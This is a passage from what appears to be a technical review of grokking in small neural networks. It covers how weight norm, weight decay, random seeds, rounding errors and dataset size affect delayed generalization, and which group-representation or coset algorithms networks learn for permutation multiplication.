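Truong and colleagues report κ for 13 seeds at this setting, with a median of 0.27 and a coefficient of variation of 32%. This measures the spread of κ rather than of grokking time, but if V_mem and V* were the same across runs, delays would also vary by about a third. This estimate of the spread is hard to use because they calculate κ from how fast the weights shrink between memorization and grokking, so it depends partly on the delay it is meant to explain. The 13 seeds may also include duplicates, since elsewhere they count only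 three distinct transformer runs on addition at this setting after removing duplicate records. Duplicates would explain why the median and the lower quartile are both 0.27.

The law can also suggest why seeds matter more near the boundary. Because of AdamW's constant pushes, V levels off at a floor F instead of shrinking to zero. The delay is then proportional to

ln[(V_mem − F) / (V* − F)].

If V_mem is 11,800, the threshold V* is 2,500 and the floor is 500, close to where the weights settle at the main setting, a seed whose threshold is 5% lower takes about 4% longer to reach it. With a floor of 2,300, the same seed takes 25% longer, and a seed whose threshold is 10% lower never reaches it. In the approximation that Truong and colleagues use, the floor is proportional to η/λ, so lowering the weight decay raises the floor. This is consistent with grokking being unreliable at low weight decay,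 but nobody seems to have tested whether it explains the spread between seeds.

### Holding the norm fixed

If the law were literally true, a network would generalize as soon as its norm reached the threshold. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* tested this with a perceptron on addition mod 59. In ordinary runs, the norm at grokking was about 54.6 and varied by only 1 to 2% across training fractions. After memorization, the paper then rescaled all the weights at every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of this value.

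| Norm, relative to the norm at which ordinary runs grok | Median grokking time (16 seeds) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 steps |
| 1.00 | 4,077 steps |
| 1.15 | 13,426 steps |
| 1.30 | 27,925 steps |

Networks grokked at every norm in the table, so no particular norm is necessary. But networks held exactly at the usual norm still needed about 4,000 steps, so reaching that norm isn't enough to make a network grok immediately. Grokking time grows exponentially with the norm up to about 1.25 times its usual value, roughly doubling with every extra 10% of the usual norm. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalization (a step that rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size), the same increase multiplied grokking time by nearly five. Raising the learning rate eightfold had a smaller effect, shortening grokking time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

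Something besides shrinkage must therefore take time, and a larger norm slows it down. Truong and colleagues propose that the weights also have to change direction. A network's weights, written as one long list of numbers, define a direction in a high-dimensional space. In their networks, this direction had to turn by about 47° from where it was at memorization before the network generalized. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not turn it.

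Truong and colleagues tested the role of the weight norm by multiplying every weight by 0.9 at the moment of memorization. By their norm law, grokking should have come about 420 steps sooner. Instead, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps faster to 419 slower. With three runs, this is only mild evidence against an account based on the norm alone. When they froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorization, none of six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, and the direction of the weights turned by only 10 to 13°. They measured the norm changing about four times faster than the direction, but in an appendix they inconsistently describe the norm as the slower of the two.

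These two studies share three researchers, so they do not confirm each other independently. Their results also don't fully agree. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* finds that in a transformer with layer normalization, only the norm of the output weights is still stable at grokking, not the total norm. Truong and colleagues' transformer uses layer normalization, yet their law relies on the total norm.

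### Larger initial weights

Experimenters can lengthen the delay by multiplying all the initial weights by a constant s > 1. Under the simplest law, this adds ln(s)/(ηλ) steps, provided that memorization does not change the norm much. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, making the weights eight times larger would add about 2,080 steps.

*Omnigrok* attributes the extra delay to the time weight decay needs to shrink the larger weights. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes late generalization to a change in how the network learns. In lazy training, a network with large weights can fit its training examples by changing each weight relatively little, so its internal features stay almost as random as they were at the start. The network generalizes when those features begin to change. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit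 Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a related shift from an early solution that relies on fixed features to a late one with minimal norm.

Starting with smaller weights does not reliably shorten the delay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks with reduced initial weights grokked at about the usual time because their weight norm returned to its usual path. Memorizing the data raises the norm, which peaked near step 340 before weight decay began to reduce it. Rescaling the weights once after memorization, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the norm at which ordinary runs grok, also changed the median grokking time by no more than about 15%.

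The experimenter chooses the initialization scale, though, and the seed hardly affects it. For 220,000 random weights with the same spread, the total norm varies by about 0.15% between seeds. By the simplest law, this changes the delay by one or two steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Seeds must therefore affect grokking time mainly through how the weights are arranged, not their overall size. The pruning experiments of Minegishi and colleagues support this, since their tickets grokked faster than networks with the same initial norm.

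*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay. Among those 14, the norm at memorization was almost uncorrelated with grokking time (correlation 0.06). The paper claims that the speed at which the norm falls predicts grokking time, but it gives no correlation for this and also lists the claim among its predictions for future work.

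### When weight decay begins to set the pace

Under the simplest law, briefly raising weight decay by Δλ for τ epochs adds as much shrinking as τΔλ/λ epochs of ordinary training, so the network should also grok that much earlier, no matter when during the delay the change happens. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* tested when such changes have an orderly effect, using 30 runs of the parity-matching task, 24 of sparse parity and 16 of addition mod 67.

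For each run, the researchers saved the complete training state every 25 epochs from memorization until 1,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%. From each saved state they started ten copies, changed the weight decay of each copy for 500 epochs, and then restored the original value. They trained 239,260 copies in total. The changes ranged from −0.25 to +0.25, and the normal weight decay was 5, 1.5 and 2 in the three tasks. For addition mod 67, the simplest law predicts that the largest increase should make grokking happen about 62 epochs earlier.

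Early in the delay, changing the copies' weight decay had no consistent effect on when they grokked. A small increase could make a network grok earlier or later, and a larger increase did not reliably have a larger effect. Later in the delay, the more weight decay a copy had, the earlier it grokked. In one parity-matching run, which memorized by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600, this pattern appeared around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance.

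The researchers also checked whether the changes led to different solutions. They took the weights of each copy and of the original run when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. After early changes, the networks along this line often had a much higher test loss than those at the ends, which suggests that the copy had reached a different solution. After late changes, this rise in loss almost disappeared, although the change in timing remained.

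These results help explain why grokking time is hard to predict from the initial weights. In parity matching, the changes were only 1 to 5% of the normal weight decay, yet early on they could make grokking happen sooner or later. Small differences in the first half of the delay can therefore grow into large ones, as when rounding changes the outcomes of Ootani's runs.

The experiments also show that weight decay can control timing without reducing the overall weight norm. In the parity-matching runs, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for nearly the whole delay, because the updates that lower the loss roughly offset weight decay. It began to decline steadily only around when test loss began to improve. In the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly before generalization. The simplest law therefore describes modular addition better than it describes parity matching.

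The 30 parity-matching and 24 sparse-parity runs are unusually clean examples of grokking because the researchers selected them for a long delay and a sharp rise in accuracy. Of the 1,000 parity-matching runs, 105 met all the criteria, as did 24 of the 508 sparse-parity runs. The 16 addition runs are a better guide to ordinary behaviour because the researchers used seeds 1 to 16 without selection. They found very consistent results across these seeds.

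### Averaging when some runs have not finished

If a run has not grokked when training stops, its grokking time is known only to exceed the training budget. Statisticians call such runs right-censored. Leaving them out of an average removes the slowest runs and makes the average too low.

Suppose ten runs with different seeds each last 20,000 steps. Seven grok, at steps 6,000, 8,000, 9,000, 11,000, 13,000, 16,000 and 19,000. If training had continued, the other three would have grokked at steps 24,000, 31,000 and 43,000.

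| Way of averaging | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all ten with unlimited time | 18,000 |
| Mean of the seven that finished | 11,700 |
| Mean with 20,000 filled in for the other three | 14,200 |
| Median of all ten, counting the other three as "over 20,000" | 14,500 |

The mean of the finished runs is 35% too low, and using the training budget as the grokking time for unfinished runs corrects less than half of the error. The median is exactly right because it depends only on the fifth and sixth fastest runs, and it stays right as long as more than half of the runs finish.

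Dropping unfinished runs also distorts comparisons. If halving the weight decay doubled every seed's grokking time in this example, only three seeds would finish, at steps 12,000, 16,000 and 18,000. Their mean is 15,300, so grokking would appear to have slowed by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. A power law fitted to the two means would give weight decay an exponent of −0.4 instead of the true −1. For this reason, the exponents from the 384-setting sweep may be too close to zero.

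The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs that have not grokked by a given step, even when some runs stop early, for example because they crash. At each step where a run groks, it takes the runs that were still training and had not grokked before that step, calculates the share that still have not, and multiplies this by the shares from earlier steps. Suppose that the run due to grok at step 16,000 crashed at step 12,000. Four of the ten runs had grokked by then, so the estimate is 60%. At step 13,000, one of the five remaining runs groks, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × 4/5, or 48%. The crashed run counts until it stops and is then left out of the calculation.

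*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fitted a Weibull model to 356 runs, finished and unfinished together. This model allows the chance of grokking to rise or fall as training goes on, and the fit suggests that it rises mildly. The model correctly predicts which of two runs will grok first in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its coefficients had the same signs as those of the simple fit, but the study does not report their sizes, so it is unclear how much including the 59 unfinished runs would change the exponents.

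In the norm-clamping experiments, a short training budget made delayed grokking look like no grokking. With the norm held at 1.3 times the usual value and a learning rate of 0.001, no seed grokked within 20,000 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that its researchers had earlier taken this as evidence that a high norm prevents grokking. Within 30,000 steps, however, at least 12 of the 16 seeds grokked. In a rerun with 12 seeds and 160,000 steps, all 12 grokked, the slowest before step 47,000.

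## Why do some runs never generalize?

A run that ends with perfect training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy may have stopped too early, permanently memorized the training data, or generalized earlier and then lost the ability. These cases look alike at the end of training, and few studies include the extra experiments needed to tell them apart. Whether a network can generalize at all depends most on the amount of training data. When there is barely enough, the outcome often depends on the random seed, and in one very small transformer it sometimes depended on rounding errors.

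### How to tell the failures apart

Training a run for longer can show whether it had just run out of time, but generalization can take millions of epochs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a hand-picked transformer trained on 1,532 of the 12,769 pairs for addition mod 113. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. A study that stopped at 150,000 steps would have ended less than 2% of the way to the first rise.

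Longer training can't prove that a run will never generalize, because it might still do so later. A better test is to take a network that already generalizes and continue training it on the small dataset. If the network returns to memorization, training on that dataset favours memorization.

Detecting a run that generalized and later collapsed requires its whole accuracy curve. Ootani applies the 70% threshold to a run's best held-out accuracy, so such a run would count as a success, while a study that uses final accuracy would count it as a failure. Grok rates from the two kinds of study are comparable only if such collapses are rare.

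### Why memorization can win

Varma and colleagues explain both grokking and its absence by the size of the weights each solution needs. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can still lower the loss by raising its logits, which increases the probability it assigns to the correct answers. Larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, training with weight decay strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

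On this account, grokking occurs when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how much each table contributed. When the generalizing table needed half as much norm as the memorizing one and was learned more slowly, test loss fell late. When it needed twice as much norm, test loss never fell. When both tables were learned at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

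Dataset size matters because a memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, while a generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for it. Memorization therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. It probably needs less parameter norm than generalization for a handful of examples, but more for a large dataset. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Well below it, a network should not grok however long it trains. The strength of weight decay should not move this point, which depends only on which circuit needs less norm, but stronger weight decay can make the network switch to the generalizing circuit sooner.

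To measure efficiency, some networks were trained on random answers, so they could only memorize the examples. Others were trained on large datasets and kept only if their logits came almost entirely from the cosine formula. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, but the generalizing ones did not.

Efficiency also varied considerably between seeds. Varma and colleagues speculate that different seeds lead to different circuits for the same algorithm, for instance with different key frequencies, and that some are more efficient than others. The critical dataset size would then differ between runs, so a dataset large enough for one seed could be too small for another.

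### Partial and reversed grokking

The account predicts that a network can lose a solution it has already found. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they were right on every pair, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. New examples can't have caused the drop, because the smaller dataset contained none.

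Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them and middling test accuracy. The theory allows this result, called semi-grokking, but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for it by training ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with clear semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others hovered at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing completely. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the partial runs would have generalized fully, and many of the runs that had not generalized at all would have done so at least partly.

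The critical size also varies with a network's starting weights. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had first learned the full table still scored about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples. Between these sizes, a network can apparently keep a generalizing solution that it would struggle to find from scratch. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

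### How the efficiency account has fared

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (*When Data Falls Short*, 2025) trained one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction mod 107. With 20% of the pairs as training data, none grokked within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay, and the paper describes grokking below the critical threshold as impossible. But 20% of the pairs is about 2,290 examples, more than Varma and colleagues used in runs that generalized after millions of epochs. The result probably reflects the 30,000-iteration limit rather than the dataset size below which memorization becomes the better solution.

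Singh and colleagues also used knowledge distillation, training networks partly to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation mod 113. These networks generalized quickly from the same 20% of pairs, so a lack of data doesn't make the generalizing solution unreachable. The experiment is a weak test of the efficiency account, though, because the imitated network's probabilities contain information that the correct answers alone do not.

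Singh and colleagues also saw the weight norm rise while networks grokked, even without weight decay, and concluded that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm is essential to grokking. A rising norm is compatible with the efficiency account if the logits rise enough to match. Grokking without weight decay is a more serious problem for that account, and Varma and colleagues had already called their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions, much as weight decay does, but they do not test this.

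Later work has so far supported the idea that grokking requires a critical amount of data better than the idea that weight norm fully explains grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites one study that found language models also grok only above a critical amount of data, and another that found the norm alone cannot explain grokking.

### Grok rates in a transformer with 11,856 weights

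Ootani's preprint of July 2026 is the most direct study of how often grokking fails. Ootani took a published pretrained language model, so small that it performs at chance on standard benchmarks, and trained it on modular arithmetic written as text. Runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, and most comparisons used ten or more seeds per setting. With ten seeds, the 95% interval for the grok rate extends about 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so Ootani treats differences below about 30 points as noise.

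The grok rate jumped from almost none to almost all as the training fraction grew. The table shows how many seeds grokked on sums and products of four digits:

| Task | 5% of the table | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd mod 9 | not run | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd mod 10 | not run | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

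The threshold rises with the modulus and depends much less on the formula. In a repeat with ten seeds and 20% of the table, all ten networks grokked on each formula mod 8, but only four grokked on the first formula mod 10 and three on the second formula mod 10. With 30% of the table, at least nine of ten grokked in every case. Results were similar on a task with three digits, ab + c. With 60% of the table, every seed grokked for moduli up to 8, but only half did for 9 and 30% for 10.

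Ootani attributes this pattern to the number of possible answers. However, the inputs were always the digits 0 to 9, and modulo 7 the digits 7, 8 and 9 behave exactly like 0, 1 and 2. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 10,000 four-digit problems are then distinct, while modulo 10 all of them are. A lower modulus therefore also means more repetition, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Neither explains why, near the threshold at 30% of the table, no seed grokked the three-digit task mod 5, although all ten did mod 6.

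When networks were trained on 80% of the (a + b) mod 10 table, 20% grokked without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1. (The paper gives ten seeds for each value, which cannot produce 27%, so that figure must come from a larger set.) At a weight decay of 1, the average best accuracy was 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing digits, so those networks had probably learned nothing rather than memorized the training data. The rise from 20% to 90% doesn't contradict the prediction that weight decay leaves the critical dataset size unchanged, because stronger weight decay may only have made networks generalize soon enough to fit within the 1,500 epochs.

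A network that correctly answers only its training pairs and their mirror images, like the transformers of Merrill and colleagues before they grokked, can pass the 70% threshold without learning to add. Those mirror images make up about 73% of the held-out pairs if the split treats (a, b) and (b, a) as separate entries. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers the two middle rates from 27% to 17% and from 90% to 70%. The rates still rise and then fall, but their values are uncertain.

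No network grokked ab + cd mod 10 from only 160 examples, even when the training examples included the intermediate results. But when Ootani trained one network on 80 multiplication examples and another on 80 addition examples, then chained them together, the pair passed the threshold for all ten seeds at a weight decay of 0.1. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the four-digit problems, while 80 examples cover 80% of each two-digit table. Much of the pair's success was memorization. With one seed, the pair was right 97% of the time when the addition network had seen the required sum in training and 10% when it had not.

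Generalizing networks had more periodic logits than the others, but any network that gives periodic answers tends to have them. A more informative result is that the embeddings did not form the circles Nanda and colleagues found, so the clock and pizza algorithms may not describe a network this small well.

It is also debatable whether all these networks grok in the usual sense. In the ten runs that generalized between epochs 320 and 760, training loss also stayed near its chance level until the network generalized, and training accuracy was only slightly higher than held-out accuracy. These runs generalized at different times mostly because the networks started learning at different times.

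### Rounding errors that change the outcome

Ootani trained networks on (a + b) mod 10 from 300 seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. The two runs for each seed differed only in rounding, yet 49 seeds grokked in only one of them. One seed's held-out accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, and another's rose from 25% to 100%.

With one thread 74 seeds grokked, and with four threads 81 did. The overall rate barely moved because 28 seeds grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one. The 95% interval for the effect of using four threads instead of one runs from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 7. Sixteen threads gave exactly the same weights as four. Of 100 seeds run on both a CPU and a GPU, 86 grokked on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 had different outcomes on the two.

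Most outcomes still depended on the seed. If each run's outcome were an independent draw at these grok rates, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have different outcomes at different thread counts, more than twice the observed number. In the comparison with the graphics processor, independent draws would give about 25 differences in 100 seeds, slightly more than the observed 19. A seed's result in that comparison is therefore a poor predictor of whether the same seed will grok on other hardware.

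### Three conclusions that did not survive

Ootani had initially drawn three conclusions from small comparisons, and the larger experiments overturned all of them:

- **The task is too hard.** No seed grokked ab + cd mod 10 when the networks trained on about 8% of the table. With 40%, the same model learned the task almost perfectly.
- **More threads change the grok rate.** An early comparison appeared to show a drop from 95% to 55%. Across 300 paired seeds, the rates were 25% and 27%.
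- **Graphics processors suppress grokking.** An early comparison gave 45% against 95% on an ordinary processor. Across 100 paired seeds, the rates were 85% and 86%.

Ootani describes all three as mistakes caused by seeds. This fits the comparisons between threads and processors, where individual runs differed but the rates did not. It doesn't fit the apparent limit on difficulty, which came from ten failures in ten seeds. More seeds at the same setting would only have confirmed that limit, and changing the training fraction showed that it was not real. Ootani recommends fixing the number of threads and the device, and using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison. The mistake about difficulty suggests also varying the settings before deciding that a network can't learn a task.

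### Softmax collapse

In networks trained without weight decay, rounding errors can stop learning. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by scaling up its logits without changing any answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that weight updates then closely follow the direction that scales up the logits, especially in the last layer.

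The logits eventually become so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to 0. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the correct answer the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves exactly 1, so the probability rounds to 1 when m exceeds about 16.6. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, for example, the margin is 17.3, and standard software reports a loss of 0 instead of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient that should raise the correct logit also becomes 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

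They trained perceptrons without weight decay on addition mod 113 and counted the training examples in this state. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic and sooner with smaller datasets. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, collapse set in before test accuracy had improved at all. Deliberately setting the gradients of the correct answers to zero stopped generalization in much the same way, which is good evidence that collapse causes the failure.

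One fix, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, using x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With StableMax, the same perceptrons grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose as they grokked. The other fix, ⊥Grad, blocks the shortcut by removing the part of each update that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction mod 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no delay.

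StableMax changes the loss function as well as the arithmetic, so it is unclear from StableMax alone how much of the improvement comes from avoiding rounding errors. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) changes only the arithmetic, computing the gradient of the correct logit as minus the sum of the other gradients. This is mathematically the same quantity but is not lost to rounding. In five seeds on a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both reached 61% test accuracy. When the margin then crossed 16.6, the standard version dropped to 23% while the corrected one continued to 85%.

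Weight decay does not fully remove the problem. With a weight decay of 1 on addition mod 31, the standard version averaged 94% test accuracy and the corrected one 100%. Barron and colleagues show that weight decay and a small constant in AdamW hold the margin at about 18.4 under common settings, just above the point where collapse begins, so examples move in and out of collapse. While the gradients are close to zero, AdamW's running estimate of their size shrinks. When a gradient returns, AdamW divides it by this tiny estimate and takes a huge step, which makes the loss spike. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also traces these spikes, known as slingshots, to limited precision.

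Softmax collapse and the thread-count flips both come from rounding. Collapse halts learning or damages a solution, and correcting the calculation improves the average result. Changing the number of threads helps about as many seeds as it harms, and neither order of addition is the correct one. Collapse also needs a training loss close to zero, whereas Ootani's ten successful seeds were still near chance when they began to learn. Some of the failed runs may have collapsed later, and repeating the 300 pairs with the corrected loss would test whether collapse contributes to the flips.

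### Generalizing and then losing it

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) kept training networks long after they had grokked. A one-layer transformer on modular addition averaged 97% test accuracy after grokking and 68% later, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this late decline anti-grokking, and saw similar declines in an image classifier and a larger transformer that learned to combine facts. Unlike ungrokking, anti-grokking happens without any change to the dataset, as *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) had already noted for networks trained for about 10 million steps without weight decay.

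In the image classifier, a weight decay of 0.01 made the decline much smaller. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same effect for a perceptron. Neither paper reports this comparison for modular addition. Softmax collapse can't explain the image classifier's decline, because that network used 64-bit arithmetic and a squared-error loss with no softmax. It remains a possible cause in the modular-addition run, because Prakash and Martin do not state the loss or the numerical precision.

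Their main contribution is a way to detect the decline from the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, then compare the shuffled matrix's spectrum, a summary of how strongly it stretches different directions, with the spectrum expected from random numbers. Values far outside the expected range, which they call correlation traps, indicate that a few weights have become extreme. In the addition network, they found no traps before or during grokking and about five per matrix during the decline. Traps are better evidence that something has changed than of what went wrong, since removing one usually lowered accuracy or hardly affected it.

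There is little evidence across seeds. Prakash and Martin report that every seed they analyzed went through the same phases in the same order, and that the start of the decline varied modestly. They do not say how many seeds they analyzed, and their accuracy spreads are across checkpoints within a phase rather than across seeds. The only seed they list for the image classifier is 0. There is therefore no estimate of how often a network that has grokked modular addition later loses the solution, or of how strongly grokking early is associated with losing it early.

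## Do networks trained on other algorithmic tasks also learn different algorithms?

The random seed also affects what networks learn on other tasks, but how much depends on the task. Small networks trained to multiply permutations seem to share one general method, but differ in which building blocks they use and when they acquire them. Researchers have disagreed about what the shared method is, and the dispute is only partly settled. Language models trained to follow a long sequence of permutations learn one of two algorithms, largely by chance.

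### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Starting from the row A B C, swapping the ends gives C B A, and then swapping the first two places gives B C A. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. So the order matters, unlike in addition.

The permutations of a fixed number of objects form a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc), one element must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5, and the 720 permutations of six objects form S6. The numbers 0 to p − 1 with addition mod p form the cyclic group C_p, so modular addition is a special case of group multiplication.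 The multiplication table for S5 has 14,400 entries, and a network can learn to fill it in just as it learns an addition table.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the elements' product. For permutations, each matrix can have a single 1 in every row and column and 0 elsewhere. With three items, the swap of the first two places has the rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1), and the swap of the ends has the rows (0 0 1), (0 1 0) and (1 0 0). Their product has the rows (0 1 0), (0 0 1) and (1 0 0), which turns A B C into B C A. For C_p, the number a becomes a rotation by 2πka/p, so each frequency k gives a different representation.

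Some representations split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices above never change the sum of the three values they rearrange, and taking out that fixed part leaves a representation by 2 × 2 matrices, which cannot be split further. Representations of this kind are called irreducible. S5 has seven:

- the trivial representation, in which every element is the number 1
- sign, which is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number
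- standard, by 4 × 4 matrices, which comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices
- standard-sign, also 4 × 4, which multiplies the standard matrices by the sign
- two representations by 5 × 5 matrices, labelled 5d-a and 5d-b, and one by 6 × 6 matrices

### One algorithm for every group

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use representations to multiply in any finite group. Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the algorithm has three steps:

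1. The embeddings turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate c a logit equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

The trace is largest when the matrix leaves everything unchanged, which happens when c is the right answer. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the algorithm reduces to the one Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. For the standard representation of S5, the trace is the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer one swap away scores 2. The sign representation raises the scores of all 60 answers with the right parity (even or odd) and lowers the rest. It cannot solve the task alone, but it lowers the scores of answers one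 swap away.

To test this, Chughtai and colleagues trained a perceptron with 128 neurons, which concatenates the embeddings of a and b, on 40% of the S5 table for 250,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. The trained network used only the sign and standard representations, with 7 neurons for sign, 119 for standard and 2 that were never active. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and deleting everything else from the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. Deleting the standard matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

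The evidence is weakest for the second step, in which the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b). The product ρ(ab) accounts for only 11% of the variance of the neurons for the standard representation, while the separate ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms account for 77%. Chughtai and colleagues show how a few ReLUs can multiply two signs, but not how the network multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices. The formula also fits the logits less closely in other networks, explaining between 39 and 85% of the variance across four S5 perceptrons, compared with 93 to 98% for addition mod 113. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the gap to the ReLUs' inexact multiplication.

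### Which representations each seed learns

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks trained alike learn the same representations (strong universality) or only the same general algorithm (weak universality). They trained a perceptron and a one-layer transformer, each with four seeds, on seven groups: C113, C118, S5, S6, A5 (the 60 even permutations of five objects), and D59 and D61 (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides). This gave 56 networks, and they trained another 50 perceptrons on S5.

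The table shows which representations the perceptrons learned for S5 and S6, in the order they appeared. The labels 5d-a and 5d-b refer to different matrices in the two groups.

| Seed | S5 | S6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | 5d-b, standard-sign, 5d-a, standard |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard, 5d-b |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard-sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard |
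| 4 | sign, standard | sign, 5d-b, standard-sign, standard |

For S6, the representation 5d-b came first with one seed and fourth with another. The 50 additional perceptrons trained on S5 usually learned two representations, most often sign and standard, and none learned the 6 × 6 representation. All the networks still seemed to use the three-step algorithm, which is why Chughtai and colleagues favour the weak form of universality.

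They also write that networks with the same representations may learn them in different orders. But in their lists for the 56 networks, whenever two seeds of the same design learned the same set for a group, they learned it in the same order.

The order in which a network learns representations can affect how grokking appears in the loss curve. The main S5 network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. In a run with another seed, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned a 5 × 5 representation around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

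The number of representations varies too, though the counts probably overstate the number of independent choices. Perceptrons trained on C113 learned 10 to 15 frequencies, and transformers learned three or four. A frequency counts as learned if its correlation with the logits exceeds 0.005, a low threshold. One perceptron learned frequencies 7, 22, 25, 24, 36 and 30, followed by 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are the doubles of five of the first six, since 2 × 36 = 72 gives the same circle as 41 when p = 113. They look like the weak second components that Yip and colleagues found at twice a neuron's main frequency. If so, this network made about six independent choices.

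### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same perceptron design and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, each with a different seed, and looked at each neuron's summed input before the ReLU. For most neurons, each input contributed only a few distinct values, which divided the permutations into sets of equal size.

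These sets are cosets. The 24 permutations in S5 that leave object A in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S5. The 24 permutations that move A to the second place form a coset of that subgroup, and each other place has its own coset.

One neuron helps to determine whether the answer puts A in the fifth place. This happens when the first permutation moves A to the place from which the second permutation fills the fifth. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, in order. It takes the value of the place where the first permutation puts A and subtracts the value of the place from which the second permutation fills the fifth. The result is zero only when the two places match. For example, if the first permutation puts A in the second place and the second permutation fills the fifth from the fourth, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so A does not end up fifth.

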